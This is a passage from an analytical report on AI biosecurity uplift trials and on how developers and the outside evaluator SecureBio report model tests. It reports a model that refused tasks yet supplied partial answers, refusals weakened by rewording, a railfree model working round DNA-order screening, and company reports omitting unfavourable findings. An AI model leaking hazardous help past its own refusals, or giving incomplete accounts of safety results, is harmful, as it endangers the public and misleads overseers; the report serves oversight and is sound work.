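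Critics thought the correction was inappropriate, and OpenAI's discussion partly supports them. The company wanted the trial to work as a "tripwire", and it wrote that missing a real danger could be far worse than a false alarm. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. Although OpenAI's conclusion was more reassuring than its data, the company published the information critics needed to make this argument.

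OpenAI also deliberately kept the trial small because every participant would learn something about making weapons. It acknowledged that with 100 people the trial could detect only very large effects. Participants had to be US citizens or permanent residents, pass a criminal background check and sign an NDA.

OpenAI disclosed the exact version of GPT-4, average scores and one example task, and referred readers to an appendix for raw data. It withheld the other tasks and the grading rubric as information hazards. That is a good reason to withhold the rubric, which was based on model answers, but a less convincing one for the tasks, since OpenAI also reported that step-by-step methods were "just a quick internet search away". Protecting the tasks for reuse would have been a better reason, because OpenAI wanted to repeat the evaluation.

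Walsh also pointed out that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones, so the scores could hide what people had learned. His complaint that OpenAI had used only one threat scenario seems mistaken or at least too compressed, since OpenAI says that each of the five tasks involved a different process and a different biological agent.

### Anthropic's trials

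Anthropic's later planning trials produced a more worrying result. People with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Plans made with Claude 4 models also contained substantially fewer "critical failures", though Anthropic gives the counts only in a chart.

Anthropic presents these results as an important update to a 2023 RAND experiment, which had a similar design and found no significant difference. It attributes the change to better models. That is probably part of the explanation, but Anthropic's participants used Claude with its safeguards removed, whereas some of RAND's teams had to contend with safeguards. The two studies don't show how much of the improvement came from more capable models and how much from the lack of refusals.

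The 2024 laboratory pilot showed no uplift, but this is less reassuring because all eight participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, which left the model little room to improve their results. Anthropic suggested that tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, might be less of a barrier than many experts had thought. It didn't name the version of Claude it tested. It also didn't describe the tasks, so outside biologists can't judge how basic they were.

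### The Active Site laboratory trial

Anthropic also wrote in September 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study with Sentinel Bio through the Frontier Model Forum. This was almost certainly the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

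The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety classifiers. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025.

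Participants got a list of goals but no instructions, so they had to choose their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks made up the "core sequence": keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Together they represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless, and the researchers made sure the tasks didn't add up to instructions for making a dangerous one. This let them publish the tasks and the criteria for success, which OpenAI did not do in 2024.

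Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The exception was DNA assembly, where 16% succeeded with AI and 18% without. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials.

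Too few people finished the core sequence for the trial to provide much evidence on whether AI helped. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. Given the internet group's actual success rate, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to rather more than a doubling. The researchers also monitored 22 stages of progress. For 21 of them, a larger share of people reached the stage with AI than without it, but the stages overlap, and someone who reaches a late one has usually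 passed the earlier ones.

Hong and colleagues chose the core sequence as their primary outcome before the trial began. They devised the combined analysis after learning that few people had finished, and they label it post hoc. The 1.4 from that analysis is therefore more exploratory than the 5.2% and 6.6% for the core sequence, but quoting only those percentages leaves out most of the information in the trial.

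The trial gives fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make the average novice several times better at laboratory work. It doesn't show how much they would help a trained biologist, or an unusually talented and determined novice, who would be a more likely attacker. Participants also didn't have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

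In a companion project, forecasters estimated that even if a future repeat of the trial found a much larger effect, a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as high, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Although this estimate is a judgement, it is one of the few attempts to connect uplift in a trial to the risk of an outbreak.

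### Who controlled the laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial with AsPredicted, a registration service, recording their main question and method before they had any results. They filed the first registration before participants started, and the detailed statistical plan after participants had started but before the analysts knew who had been using AI.

After the last session, the researchers cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received only small volumes of the DNA they needed. The people assessing the samples didn't know who was in which group, and an independent statistician had assigned the groups, which makes it less likely that the researchers changed the threshold to favor one group.

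The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the study by Hong and colleagues. The companies whose products were tested contributed through the Forum. Hong and colleagues consulted funders about the design but gave them no authority over it. They also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with the design and operations. None of the 12 authors lists an affiliation with a developer.

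Publication required the approval of a ten-person advisory board, which considered the ethical risks of publishing and "authorized publication". Its members included Jens Kuhn, one of the experts who read chatbot transcripts for the New York Times. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the board.

This arrangement is much better than approval by the developer alone, because most of the people deciding had no obvious stake in the result and several could judge a biological hazard. But the paper doesn't explain whether one member could have blocked publication, whether the board asked for changes, or whether any company read a draft. The industry representative could have learned about an alarming result early and argued against releasing it. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, and the industry had little reason to object to such a reassuring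 result.

The statistical plan and the analysis code are public. The paper's statements on data and code don't list the participants' individual results or their conversations with the models, so outsiders can read the calculations but can't rerun them on the data. Hong and colleagues give no reason for leaving these out. Privacy is an obvious reason to withhold the conversations, and a record of how beginners learned to make even a harmless virus might be mildly hazardous. Neither reason applies strongly to an anonymized table of each participant's task results.

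### The Los Alamos study

OpenAI's laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory eventually led to published results, but the study had changed a great deal by then. OpenAI (2024) announced it in July 2024 as the first experiment to test multimodal models, which can handle images and sound as well as text, in a laboratory. Experts and novices would show GPT-4o their equipment through a camera and ask it questions. The project would include safety evaluations of GPT-4o and of a voice system that OpenAI had not yet released.

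Los Alamos National Laboratory's notice *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) reported that AI could "uplift the skills of novice actors", for both good and bad purposes, but included no numbers.

The results came out in December 2025, 17 months after the announcement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1, a text-based model. Four of the five with ChatGPT completed the procedure within two attempts, compared with three of the five without it. Chemical analysis found the right product for three people with ChatGPT and two without it.

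A difference of one person does not support a conclusion, and staff also helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was too small for statistical significance. They found it more useful to watch how people used the model, and they recommend designing future studies around such observations. Their results are consistent with the uplift that Los Alamos announced in July, but anyone who read only that notice would have expected much stronger evidence.

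The paper partly explains why the researchers replaced GPT-4o. Volunteers in an early version of the study found the voice and video distracting, and the model kept telling them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem. The researchers published no scores for GPT-4o and no results for experts, so the public learned very little about the systems and people that OpenAI had featured in its announcement. The simplest explanation for these gaps is that a small project ran into practical trouble. OpenAI may have received more detailed results privately, but neither organisation has reported this.

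Los Alamos paid for the study and employed all four authors, while OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice. The government laboratory could therefore publish an account of OpenAI's product under its own scientists' names. By the time the study was published, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, so the results described an outdated model.

### The studies compared

The table covers what each study made public. For RAND, it relies on Walsh's account.

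| Study | Model named | Data shared | Prompts or tasks shared | Independent authors | Stated reason for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Gryphon, 2023 | No | None in Casagrande's statement | Topics only | Casagrande, whose firm worked for Anthropic | Limited to "what can be shared publicly" |
| RAND, 2024 | No | Average scores | Not mentioned by Walsh | Yes | Not mentioned by Walsh |
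| OpenAI and Gryphon, 2024 | Yes | Averages; raw data in an appendix | One example task | Casagrande, one of 13 authors | Hazard |
| Anthropic's laboratory pilot, 2024 | "A version of Claude" | Overall finding only | No | None named | None |
| Anthropic's planning trials, 2025 | Yes | Average scores; chart of failures | No | None named | Some results too sensitive |
| Los Alamos and OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Pass or fail for each person | Task described; no conversations | Yes, all from Los Alamos | None |
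| Active Site, 2026 | Yes | Group results; plan and code | Tasks and criteria; no conversations | Yes | None |

The later studies with outside authors are the most open, partly because their tasks were less hazardous. Los Alamos and Active Site asked people to do harmless things, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic asked them to plan attacks. But hazard doesn't explain every omission. Naming the version of Claude used in a pilot with basic protocols would pose no obvious danger, and the missing pass marks for eight people would fit in one line.

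None of the tasks in the table fully reproduces an actual attack, which is what the public most wants to know about. A planning trial can use realistic goals but involves no laboratory work, while a laboratory trial tests practical skill but has to use a safe substitute. These limits would remain even if every score and prompt were published.

### Do companies suppress alarming results?

A developer has an obvious motive to hide evidence that its product helps people make weapons. The published studies contain a few hints that developers have done so, though none is very strong.

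Casagrande's account of the RAND exercise differs from RAND's own. In December 2023, a month before the final report, he told the Senate forum about a study that RAND had run with Gryphon, almost certainly the same one. He said that groups with a model planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than groups without one, but that the scientific side showed no significant difference. RAND concluded in its published report that the models made no measurable difference to the risk.

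The alarming finding may have been withheld from publication, or it may not have held up in the final analysis. Casagrande called it preliminary because so few teams had taken part. RAND isn't an AI developer, and no evidence links a company to the change.

OpenAI's statistical correction is a better example of a company making a result look milder, but OpenAI also printed the footnote that undermines its main finding, which would be odd if it wanted to conceal the result. The missing GPT-4o results from Los Alamos are also consistent with suppression, although a model that invents red buttons would embarrass its maker rather than frighten people.

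Anthropic's planning trials count against the simple version of the suspicion. The company published a result showing that its own model more than doubled people's scores on planning a biological attack. However, it released that model with extra safeguards, which it said it had introduced because it could no longer rule out this kind of danger, so the result reflected rather well on the company. A harder test would be an alarming result about a model already on sale without such safeguards, but none of the studies in the table reports one.

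### Do companies exaggerate the danger?

The rival suspicion is that developers like frightening results because they make the product sound powerful and may encourage regulation that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Companies do advertise biological ability when they can present it as good news. In December 2025, OpenAI announced in *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) that GPT-5 had made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times more efficient. Los Alamos's paper on o1, which reported a difference of one person, is dated the day before.

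But companies have also published, or helped to pay for, results that make the danger look smaller. Anthropic reported that its laboratory pilot showed no uplift. OpenAI's headline finding in 2024 was that GPT-4 made little difference. The developers' industry body paid for a large trial in which AI did not help novices complete the core sequence. Anthropic had publicly mentioned that trial five months before the results appeared, which would have made it awkward to drop the trial.

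Independent experts also overestimated the effect. In a survey for the Active Site trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. About 5% and 7% did. People with no commercial motive can evidently expect too much from these models, so a company's alarming forecast isn't evidence of bad faith.

The published record doesn't fit either suspicion well, partly because the choice of test can matter more than any decision about what to release. Eight days after the Active Site paper, Scale AI published a summary of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). This study also compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, but on problems solved at a computer. The novices with models did much better and outperformed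 experts.

Samira Nedungadi, Seth Donoughe and Jasper Götting of SecureBio co-wrote the computer study, and in the other study Hong and colleagues thank all three for their help. It would therefore be hard to attribute the studies' different results to a wish to alarm or reassure the public. The results probably differ because answering questions about biology and doing biology are different skills, and in mid-2025 the models seem to have helped far more with the first.

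A company could mislead people without falsifying or hiding anything, simply by choosing which tests to run. If it ran only written tests, its models would look dangerous, and if it ran only short laboratory trials with beginners, they would look safe. Walsh argued that companies that fund their own studies will be suspected of a conflict of interest, while non-profits and universities with their own money may not get access to unreleased or modified models. Active Site and Los Alamos reduced these problems by using outside authors and getting help from developers, but both still tested models that the developers chose to make available.

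Nobody outside the companies knows how many uplift studies they have run, and this is the larger gap in the evidence. If a developer ran five and published only the two it liked, those two could be accurate and still give a false impression. Medical researchers register trials in advance so that others can notice when results don't appear. Outsiders could follow the Los Alamos study in the same way only because OpenAI had announced it. Developers could register each uplift study before it starts, listing the model, the number of participants, the main outcome and a reporting date, while keeping the tasks confidential.

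## Company reports and independent reports on the same model

Registering every uplift study would show readers which results were unpublished, but they would still have to judge the reports that companies publish. They can compare a company's report with a checklist of what a good report contains, or with an outside evaluator's account of the same tests. Researchers have applied a checklist to three reports from 2025, and SecureBio, an outside evaluator, has written its own reports on two OpenAI models from 2026.

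### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The checklist doesn't cover uplift studies or red teaming. It also assesses only the reporting, so a company could score well by clearly describing a weak test.

| Group of criteria | Examples of what the company should disclose |
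|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger the test bears on; the score that would raise or settle concern; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions; how graders marked them; how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | The exact version; the safeguards in place; the techniques used |
| The model's performance | Average scores; the uncertainty in them; results under other conditions |
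| Comparison | Who the human experts were and how they scored, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | The conclusion; what would overturn it; how long staff had to study the results before launch; any notable disagreements |

There are 28 criteria, but some are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and automated graders. A company loses marks for withholding a sensitive detail only if no independent body vouches for that detail in the report.

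### Three company reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti used STREAM to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose some of the most detailed reports available, all published between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or one with too little about biology to grade, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

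A report partly met a criterion if it contained all the minimum details listed in the rubric, and fully met it if it also contained most of the further details. Two analysts graded most benchmarks independently, and all three researchers then settled any differences. They also sent the grades to the companies and considered their objections. The researchers applied STREAM carefully, but because all three had helped to write it, their grading did not test whether its criteria are the right ones.

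OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result on a benchmark was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. The companies had different strengths, and between them they at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight. The total is apparently 23 rather than 28 because some criteria are alternatives to each other.

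The companies could improve their reports a good deal by copying each other. Google gave confidence intervals for its score on the Virology Capabilities Test but left out the human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but left out confidence intervals. The experts' scores greatly affect how alarming a result looks. Google's report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models on six tests. Reed and colleagues added the human scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on the others.

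OpenAI's virology result for o3 shows how a small change in method can hide progress. When OpenAI had o3 and its predecessor o1 pick one correct answer to each question, both scored 59%. On SecureBio's recommended version, which gives credit only for finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed that it used the single-answer form, but it didn't warn that this easier test might no longer distinguish between the two models.

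### Which gaps secrecy can excuse

None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these criteria: a sample question, full details of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would disprove the company's conclusion.

The need for secrecy can partly excuse the missing sample questions. Anthropic's report covered a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and a company could reasonably hesitate to print one. But without an example, readers can't tell whether answering them takes a fact or a plan. A company can black out the dangerous words, and a single example would do little to help a rival train its model on the test. Danger is a particularly weak reason to withhold examples from the Virology Capabilities Test, since SecureBio excluded overtly hazardous material from it.

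The need for secrecy can also justify leaving out some information about elicitation. Detailed instructions for getting a model's best biological work could help an attacker or a competitor, and the Frontier Model Forum would share such techniques only with trusted networks. But this doesn't justify leaving out the basic setup, since it's hard to see how that would help an attacker. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio disclosed that it had used the model's highest reasoning setting and run each knowledge test at least ten times, and it named the software and tools it gave the model for agentic tasks.

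Secrecy is a poor reason for not saying what test result would change the company's mind, because a threshold contains no biology. OpenAI has since published more of its thresholds, and they show why readers need them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) proposed that a model would be worrying if it could pick the one working protein out of five similar designs half the time. Less than three months later, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lowered that threshold to 30%. It also raised the threshold for a test of DNA design, from beating a free design tool 80% of the time to beating it 90% of the time. OpenAI based both new figures on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of its own specialists.

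The changes didn't affect OpenAI's verdict, since each model fell short of the thresholds in its own report, and one of the changes made the test stricter. But outsiders could notice the changes only because OpenAI published both sets of numbers, and a company that keeps its thresholds private can change them after seeing the results without outsiders noticing.

Secrecy is no reason to leave out uncertainty, human scores or a description of the experts. OpenAI gives human scores but labels some of them inconsistently. The GPT-5.5 report gives 22.1% as the median expert score on the virology questions, while the GPT-5.6 report gives the same figure as the mean. OpenAI also describes 54% on a protocol test first as a "consensus expert baseline" and then as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. These may be slips, but the labels matter because a model that falls just short of a strong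 expert is more worrying than one that falls just short of a typical expert.

### Two accounts of GPT-5.5

OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, two weeks after SecureBio's access ended. The report's passage on SecureBio's work repeats several of SecureBio's sentences almost word for word, including one that begins "Overall, we found", where "we" means SecureBio. SecureBio had therefore written up its main conclusions by the launch, whichever organisation published first.

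| Finding | SecureBio's report | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Results on knowledge tests | Scores for four tests, including 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test | No scores; says that the model beat all the experts |
| Refusals limited the agentic tests | Yes, with a breakdown by task | Yes |
| Rewording a request could weaken refusals | Yes | Omitted |
| Some refusals contained part of the answer | Yes | Omitted |
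| SecureBio did not test jailbreaks systematically | Yes | Yes |
| Help with planning by experts remains a "critical biosecurity consideration" | Yes | Yes |

The missing scores are the easiest omission to fix, because SecureBio published them. For its own virology test, OpenAI used a similar set of SecureBio's questions but stated in the text only that its models beat the 22.1% expert baseline. SecureBio reported the stronger result that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to beat every expert who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test.

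OpenAI's omission of the partial answers matters more. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 often declined a task and then did some of it anyway, but a reader of OpenAI's report would gather that the model refused so many protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little, which sounds reassuring. On one task, the model made a refusal statement in every run and still scored points. When SecureBio asked it to choose a design tool for a dual-use purpose, it replied that it couldn't recommend one, then listed several correct answers as options for harmless work. On a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, it refused 23% of attempts wholly or in part, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer.

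These refusals also make the model hard to score. If SecureBio counted every refusal as a failure, it would understate what a user could get from the model. If it excluded refusals, it would judge the model on the few remaining runs, which might not be typical. SecureBio reported both figures for its agentic tests. It also quoted one refusal with the purpose and tool names replaced by brackets, so the danger of publishing such details doesn't explain why OpenAI left refusals out.

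SecureBio's scientists had the same problem in roughly 22 hours of conversation with the two checkpoints. The model refused so often in two of the three scientists' specialist fields that they had trouble establishing what it knew. Outside virology, it answered freely and gave strong, accurate responses. The expert probing was therefore least informative on the subjects that mattered most, and a helpful-only version would have solved this.

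OpenAI closely follows a paragraph by SecureBio, but its version lacks SecureBio's mid-paragraph warning that rewording could weaken refusals. The documents don't show whether OpenAI cut the warning or SecureBio added it after sending OpenAI a draft. OpenAI did keep SecureBio's most worrying conclusion, about expert planning, and the admission that the safeguards might not stop a highly motivated user, both of which a company trying to hide bad news would more likely have cut.

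### Two accounts of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when a small group of partners got the model, and a fuller version followed on 9 July. SecureBio's public summary came after the preview, since it includes a test that SecureBio ran after the limited release began.

OpenAI was more open about SecureBio's numbers this time. Its July report gives scores for all four knowledge tests, including 68.3% on World Class Bio, which SecureBio rounds to 68%. The report is less clear about which version of the model produced them. OpenAI says the scores came from the "strongest reported configurations" and attributes the record results to either GPT-5.6 Sol or its railfree version, while SecureBio's summary separates the launch candidate from the railfree version.

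Comparing a railfree version of one model with the ordinary version of another can suggest an improvement that customers would never see. On ReproBAIT, which tests the ability to rebuild published biological tools, OpenAI compares 85% for the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol with 82% for GPT-5.5. According to SecureBio's summary, GPT-5.6 Sol itself also scored 82%. The extra three points might therefore come from removing the refusals rather than from greater biological skill.

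OpenAI also left out a finding in its own favour. Both organisations report that the railfree version reliably found a known but inconvenient way round one commercial DNA-screening program, but only SecureBio reports that the launch candidate refused the task outright. OpenAI's wording on how much the model could help people is, if anything, stronger than SecureBio's. OpenAI writes that SecureBio thought the model could provide "substantial uplift" to some actors, while SecureBio wrote "meaningful expert uplift" in its summary.

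The most important difference concerns safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. The biology and safeguards sections of OpenAI's July report don't mention this result. OpenAI may not have had the figure in time for the general release, but it was still adding material to the report on 3 August.

It instead gives OpenAI's own measurements. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biological prompts and 91.1% of dual-use ones. OpenAI acknowledges that both rates are slightly lower than GPT-5.5's. OpenAI also reports that, in a separate test, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological material it was supposed to catch. These figures and SecureBio's can all be correct. OpenAI counts a response as safe if it breaks no policy, so a model that answers a dangerous question with harmless generalities would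 pass. BioTIER counts refusals, and SecureBio has not yet added a way to score how useful the answers are.

The 66% is also hard to interpret without a breakdown. If SecureBio's figure covers all 398 prompts in BioTIER's refusal set, the model refused about 263. It could have refused all 249 prompts on the most catastrophic topics and answered nearly all of the 149 on legitimate but risky research. That would be a defensible policy, though more permissive than SecureBio recommends. Or the model could have answered more than half of the catastrophic prompts. SecureBio could rule out one of these possibilities by publishing the refusal rate for each group, from which an attacker would learn very little.

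Results also depend on the test date, because companies can change their safeguards overnight without renaming the model. Over about three months, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals on BioTIER rise by almost 30% after Google added a filter, while refusals by GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell. The 66% figure therefore describes GPT-5.6 Sol on the days SecureBio tested it.

### The score that changed

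SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio are inconsistent. Its report on the April tests gives the model 53.2%. Its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol puts the new model's 68% about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's July report gives 59.7%. SecureBio's two headline scores therefore suggest a gain of about 15 points between the models in under three months, while its own comparison shows a gain of about nine.

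Neither SecureBio's summary nor OpenAI's report explains the change, which is equivalent to about six more correct answers on a 96-question test. It is too large to be ordinary variation between runs, because SecureBio gave a margin of only 0.6 points either way.

Refusals can explain only part of the difference. The April checkpoint refused 4.9% of the questions. If SecureBio had first counted these as wrong and later left them out, the score would have risen to about 56%, almost four points below the later score.

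The testers may have used different software. When METR (2026) tested the same model, it disclosed that OpenAI had begun giving outside assessors a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding-agent software. SecureBio also ran GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex, but reports in a footnote that the model scored about 68% on World Class Bio without it too, so the software made little difference for that model. To explain the difference in results, the software would have had to help GPT-5.5 much more.

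The most likely explanation is that SecureBio tested a different version. It had planned to repeat its April tests on the released model, which differed slightly from the checkpoints, and the 59.7% could come from that repeat. This is an inference, and a change to the reasoning setting or to how SecureBio grades free-form answers could have had a similar effect. A new grading method would be a bigger problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score could then not be compared with other models' April scores.

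Whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appears to improve on GPT-5.4 depends on which scores are compared. With refusals left out, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% in SecureBio's April report. GPT-5.5's score was either lower, at 53.2%, or slightly higher, at 59.7%, assuming GPT-5.4's score would have stayed the same. However, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, and counting those as wrong would lower its score to roughly 48%, below both of GPT-5.5's scores.

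The scores of 53.2% and 59.7% may both be correct. For each score, readers need to know the checkpoint, the reasoning setting, the software around the model, the treatment of refusals, the grading method and the date. STREAM's reporting criteria already cover most of these details, and none of them would reveal any biology. The model's name is not enough, because two different models are now called GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released a new version in August 2026, while the July version remained in use in Codex and another product.

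### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now deal with what developers must disclose about outside testing.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | A voluntary code that signatories use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| What the developer must disclose about outside testers | Their available reports and why it chose them, or why it had none | A summary of how far they were involved | Much the same as in California |
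| Who sees it | The European AI Office; the public gets a summary | The public | The public |
| What the developer may remove from the public version | Whatever would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets and material that threatens cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws protect | Much the same as in California |

The EU code requires the most detail. Signatories must give the AI Office a full model report, including at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. No company in the STREAM comparison had published even one sample question. The code requires signatories to publish only a high-level summary of the results and safeguards, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

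Under the code, developers must attach outside evaluators' reports in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. Attaching a report doesn't mean that the developer endorses it. But the duty applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. Developers usually draft those obligations, so a strict nondisclosure agreement could keep an evaluator's report out of the file.

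SB 53's fuller reporting duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When they launch a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can do this in an ordinary model report. The law doesn't require them to name the evaluators or report what they concluded. OpenAI's July report would probably meet the requirement on outside evaluators. It mentions four private organisations that spent more than a month looking for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but doesn't name them in its account of the work.

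California requires a company that redacts information to describe what kind of information it was and explain why it removed it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. The company must also keep the full text for five years. It can't redact information merely because it is embarrassing. However, the permitted category of "trade secrets" is broad, and legislators dropped the independent audits that might have checked whether companies were using it honestly.

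New York lawmakers first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. Such records might have explained a change like the one in GPT-5.5's score. The final law largely follows California's wording instead.

Redaction rules also have a gap, because they cover text that a company removes from a document but not findings it never includes. OpenAI published reports without the 66% result or SecureBio's warning about weakened refusals, so it probably owed nobody an explanation. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a summary could in principle mislead by omission. But the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and OpenAI could point out that it had printed SecureBio's most serious conclusion about GPT-5.5 in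 full.

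## Showing full results to vetted readers and auditors

Readers could tell that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 lacked SecureBio's warning about weakened refusals because SecureBio published the warning itself. When no evaluator publishes, only someone who has seen the confidential material can notice an omission. Developers could show that material to a few outsiders in two ways. Under managed access, vetted readers get the sensitive results and everyone else gets a reduced version. In an audit, an outside team examines a company's confidential records and publishes its conclusions, which others can use without seeing the records.

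A Microsoft study of the software that checks DNA orders shows in some detail how managed access works. The study didn't test a chatbot, but it also produced results that other scientists needed and an attacker might want.

### Microsoft's study of DNA screening

Scientists who need a piece of DNA usually order it from a synthesis company, whose software checks orders for sequences linked to toxins or pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to design thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to check whether their software would flag the variants, and the software missed almost all of them.

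The researchers then extended the test to 72 proteins and roughly 70,000 variants and worked with the makers of four screening tools to fix the problem. They published the results in *Science* in October 2025 (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). Before the fixes, some tools caught hardly any of the variants that seemed most likely to work as toxins or viral proteins. The patched tools caught about 97% of them on average.

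Nobody made the proteins, so "most likely to work" is a computer's prediction. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite a later laboratory study of harmless proteins, which suggested that the design tools may not yet be able to design a working protein that the patched software misses. They expect the software to become less effective as the design tools improve.

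The team kept the flaw secret while it worked on the fixes, as software companies do with a newly discovered security hole. Horvitz had shown the first results to a White House biosecurity official, who told him he probably shouldn't distribute them, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Jacob Beal, whose company makes one of the screening tools, suggested telling anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours, since that person was already close enough to the problem.

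In July 2024 the researchers told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members, about the flaw and where to get the updated software. They posted a preprint that December. In a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann recalled that the first fixes took a week or two, while deciding what to publish took a year and a half to two years.

The companies whose software had failed helped repair it, and their employees are among the paper's 12 named authors. The companies could also describe the problem as solved by the time the public heard of it. A developer whose chatbot gives dangerous laboratory advice has a less favorable result to report, because a new filter doesn't remove the knowledge from the model.

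### How IBBIS decides who sees the data

Government agencies and biosecurity specialists gave the team conflicting advice. Some wanted full publication so that other scientists could repeat the work, and others wanted to withhold anything an attacker might use. The team left some sensitive details out of the manuscript they sent to *Science* and explained why, but the peer reviewers asked to see them. The Tech reports that the journal rejected this first version as too vague to reproduce. In the podcast, Horvitz mentions the reviewers' request but no rejection.

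*Science* accepted a compromise in which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the restricted material in three tiers: the lowest contains the protein sequences, the next adds a record of which ones the software caught, and the highest contains the code. For each item, the authors asked whether publishing it would make an attacker's work easier than public tools already did. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and a co-author of the study, said in the podcast that the final paper contained a lot of information the preprint had left out. Having a safe place for the most sensitive files seems to have let the authors publish more of the rest.

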